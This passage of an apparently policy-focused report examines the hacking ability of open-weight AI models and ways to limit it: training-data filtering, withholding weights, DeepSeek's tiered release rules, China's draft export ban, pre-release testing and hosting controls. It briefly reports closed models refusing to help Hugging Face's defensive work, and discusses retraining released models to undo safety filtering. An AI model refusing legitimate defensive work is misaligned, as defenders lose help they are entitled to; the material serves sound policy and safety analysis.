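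Further training could probably restore some of Kimi K3.1 Pro's lost hacking ability. The model still programs well, and hacking exercises suit reinforcement learning because a computer can often check the results. Moonshot also filtered later stages of training, which outsiders can repeat far more cheaply than pre-training. Retraining a model with about three trillion parameters would still take many chips and skilled engineers, so most criminals would have to wait for someone to publish a retrained copy.

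An independent laboratory could test how much computing it takes to undo the filtering. It would give several teams different computing budgets to retrain the released model, then measure how close each came to 90.5 per cent. The filtering would hold back most criminals if only the team with the largest budget reached that figure, but would gain defenders little time if a few thousand dollars were enough. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material balances cost and effectiveness well but is "not perfect".

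Filtering may remain effective for longer in biology, because a model's help there depends more on specialised knowledge and computers cannot automatically check whether a laboratory experiment would have worked.

Tencent launched its own filtered model, Hy4, on 4 November. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* reports that the company removed material on developing exploits, reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions) and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). In a longer version of the report, Sunil and Baptista write that Tencent's own specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping users break into software. Without a comparison like Moonshot's, that finding does not show how much ability the filtering removed. Tencent (2026) promised to publish system cards, which describe a model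 and its testing, along with the weights.

Defenders also need some of the material Tencent removed. Investigators use reverse engineering to analyze malware, and a hospital can pay for penetration testing to find weaknesses in its own network. When closed models refused to help Hugging Face, its staff could use GLM-5.2 instead. An open-weight model trained without the material Tencent removed might have been less useful to them.

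### Keeping the weights back

A developer can also keep its strongest model closed. Alibaba's Qwen models are the most downloaded open-weight family in the world, but on 16 November the company launched its flagship, Qwen4-Max, without publishing the weights. Alibaba also removed training data aimed at improving attack skills (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Smaller versions will have open weights, according to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*. If Alibaba trains them on Qwen4-Max's answers, some of the larger model's ability will still spread.

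Alibaba may have closed Qwen4-Max for commercial reasons, since customers now have to pay the company or its partners for access. The motive doesn't matter to an attacker who wants to download the model, but it affects how long the restriction is likely to last. A company that closed a model to earn more from it might open the next one to win back users.

One company's restraint also achieves little if a rival publishes a better model. Stan relays scores of 48.5 for Qwen4-Max and 67.2 for Kimi K3.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work done through typed commands. Moonshot had planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November, before Qwen4-Max came out.

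DeepSeek has set conditions for future releases. The policy it published on 3 December covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). The company will assess each model separately in each area and assign it one of three levels, which the business magazine Inc. Russia describes:

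| Level | Ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight models | Standard checks |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight models, but below the leading closed ones | Further risk assessment and approval by an internal ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

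If DeepSeek can't show that margin, it may delay the release, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities. It will switch off its online filters when testing models intended for download. This is a marked change from a year earlier, when Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised the company for reporting no safety testing of its v3.2 model.

DeepSeek's policy does not close any particular model. According to Delo.ua's *DeepSeek ограничит доступ к своим самым мощным моделям ИИ из-за риска кибератак*, the company still wants to keep its weights open and calls the rules a precaution until regulation is settled. DeepSeek also decides for itself whether a model's safety margin is large enough.

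Because the levels are relative, the strictest one may seldom apply while the frontier keeps moving. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed the closed frontier by at least five months on AISI's hacking tests. If later models stay that far behind, they will not reach L3 for hacking, even though each could give attackers a more capable model to download. If a pause stopped closed models from improving, DeepSeek could catch up, and its own policy would then require evidence of safety before it published a model that matched them.

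Z.ai took a different precaution with GLM-5.3. Ding and Anderson report that, before publishing the weights, the company reviewed the model's security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. Such warnings help only against flaws the developer has found.

### China's draft export ban

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed changes to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. The draft covers 40 items, 23 of them related to AI, according to Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026). The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and altering malware, and restrict exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. Ding and Anderson say that the strongest language models could face restrictions on deployment abroad.

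The public comment period closed on 15 November, and soon afterwards Infobae described the draft as a proposal not yet in force. But companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October. The form has fields for the recipient and destination, which a developer cannot know when it publishes weights for anyone to download.

The draft will probably do little to slow open-weight releases. World Journal's *中國兩大AI模型完成登記 開放海外授權* reports that the commerce ministry said it would clear exports of open-source AI technology almost as soon as companies filed, and that it did not plan to control technology already in the public domain. Within a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the procedures for open release and overseas licensing, according to a state-linked account quoted in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas,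 state media says* (2026).

These exemptions fit China's wider policy. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping called in July for encouraging open source. Charles Li of TeamT5 thinks that Beijing is trying to balance international business against strategic control, and that it increasingly regards hacking ability as a strategic asset. An export ban would not stop attackers inside China from using Chinese models, and many of the groups in the threat reports appear to be Chinese.

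The draft may have influenced developers anyway. Bloomberg's reporters describe the weakened models as following the government's proposal, but Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro within about a week of it and must have filtered the training data earlier. Moonshot could have known about the revisions in advance, because officials had been consulting the industry on them since the first half of the year. Public concern about hacking could also explain why the models were weakened.

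### Testing before the weights are public

Mandatory testing, which Amodei has proposed for all sufficiently capable models, would give someone other than the developer a say in whether to release them. The British and American institutes have already examined a foreign model before its weights became public, though they had no power to delay the release. They published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, and Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, according to Forkast.

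Governments could require developers to offer a model through their own service for a set period, perhaps two months, before publishing its weights. Moonshot left a shorter gap with Kimi K3, and both Moonshot and Tencent planned similar gaps for their autumn models. During the required period, testers would retrain a copy of the model to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Most customers could use the hosted version in the meantime, but defenders who had to keep their data on their own machines would have to wait.

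The harder choice is the threshold. Kimi K3's results on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, show how much depends on it:

| Rule for publishing weights | Would Kimi K3 have passed? |
|---|---|
| Worse at hacking than the leading closed models | Yes, with 17 steps against 28.5 |
| No better at hacking than the best open-weight model | No, because GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps |
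| Unable to complete the simulated attack | No, because it succeeded once in ten attempts |

The first rule resembles Moonshot's stated aim and the boundary of DeepSeek's L3. It would let the capability available to attackers rise as long as the frontier did. The second would block almost every improvement in open-weight hacking ability, including some that defenders could use. The third depends on what a model can do, regardless of what other developers' models can do. A foreign developer might accept it more readily, because it would not protect American companies' commercial lead.

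A fixed test still needs enough attempts. A model that completed the attack 10 per cent of the time would pass a ten-attempt test about 35 per cent of the time, by failing every attempt. Testers would need 29 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. They would also need to set the threshold somewhat below the level they feared, because attackers could improve the model after its release.

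The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* sets out a tiered alternative, in which developers could share more capable models as they showed that release was safe. This would be more flexible than a single pass mark, but a biology test and a hacking test would still need separate limits, because a model safe enough to publish on one measure could be dangerous on the other.

A testing rule could reach foreign developers only with help from their own governments or from companies that distribute their models. Chinese officials could use their country's existing registration system to ask for test results before an open release. Chinese developers would probably object to giving unpublished weights to an American agency, but a Chinese institute could run tests that both governments had agreed on. Without that cooperation, the United States could forbid its cloud companies to host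 untested models. The White House has so far exempted Chinese open-weight models from its voluntary tests. According to a commentary in Tech Policy Press, open models, foreign or domestic, should not be exempt from requirements to reduce risk.

### What can still reach published copies

Filtering, withholding and pre-release testing affect only models whose weights are not yet public. Export controls have the same limitation. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a January 2025 Biden administration rule covered some closed weights but excluded published ones.

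Controls are much more effective when one company runs the model. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers publish weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

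Companies that host open-weight models are one possible chokepoint. At one byte per parameter, a model with three trillion parameters would fill the memory of about 38 H100 chips, so many users will pay a hosting company rather than run it themselves. The hosting company can watch for abuse and ban accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls but argues that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act.

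The effect of making hosting companies liable depends on what they are liable for. Lawfare describes American proposals to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quotes the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that sanctions are "on the table". Liability for hosting any Chinese model would take useful tools away from defenders as well as attackers. If companies were instead liable for ignoring clear signs of hacking, they would have a reason to look for those signs, and the rule could cover American models too. Sanctions might discourage a developer from releasing another model, but they would not remove existing copies of its last one.

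Some proposals would restrict who may download a model. Just Security warns that export controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check their customers' identities, and that the controls would do little about domestic misuse. The checks would also come too late for models already in circulation. Transformer gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model that still circulates widely even though it was withdrawn because it could produce child sexual abuse material.

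Hosting rules would also miss many attackers, who could use a service in another country, rent chips and load their own copy, or choose a smaller model. GLM-5.3-Flash built a working attack in Anthropic's test, and the attackers that Kaspersky investigated ran their model on their own server. Governments can still test models like these after release, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and use the results to tell organisations which weaknesses to fix first.
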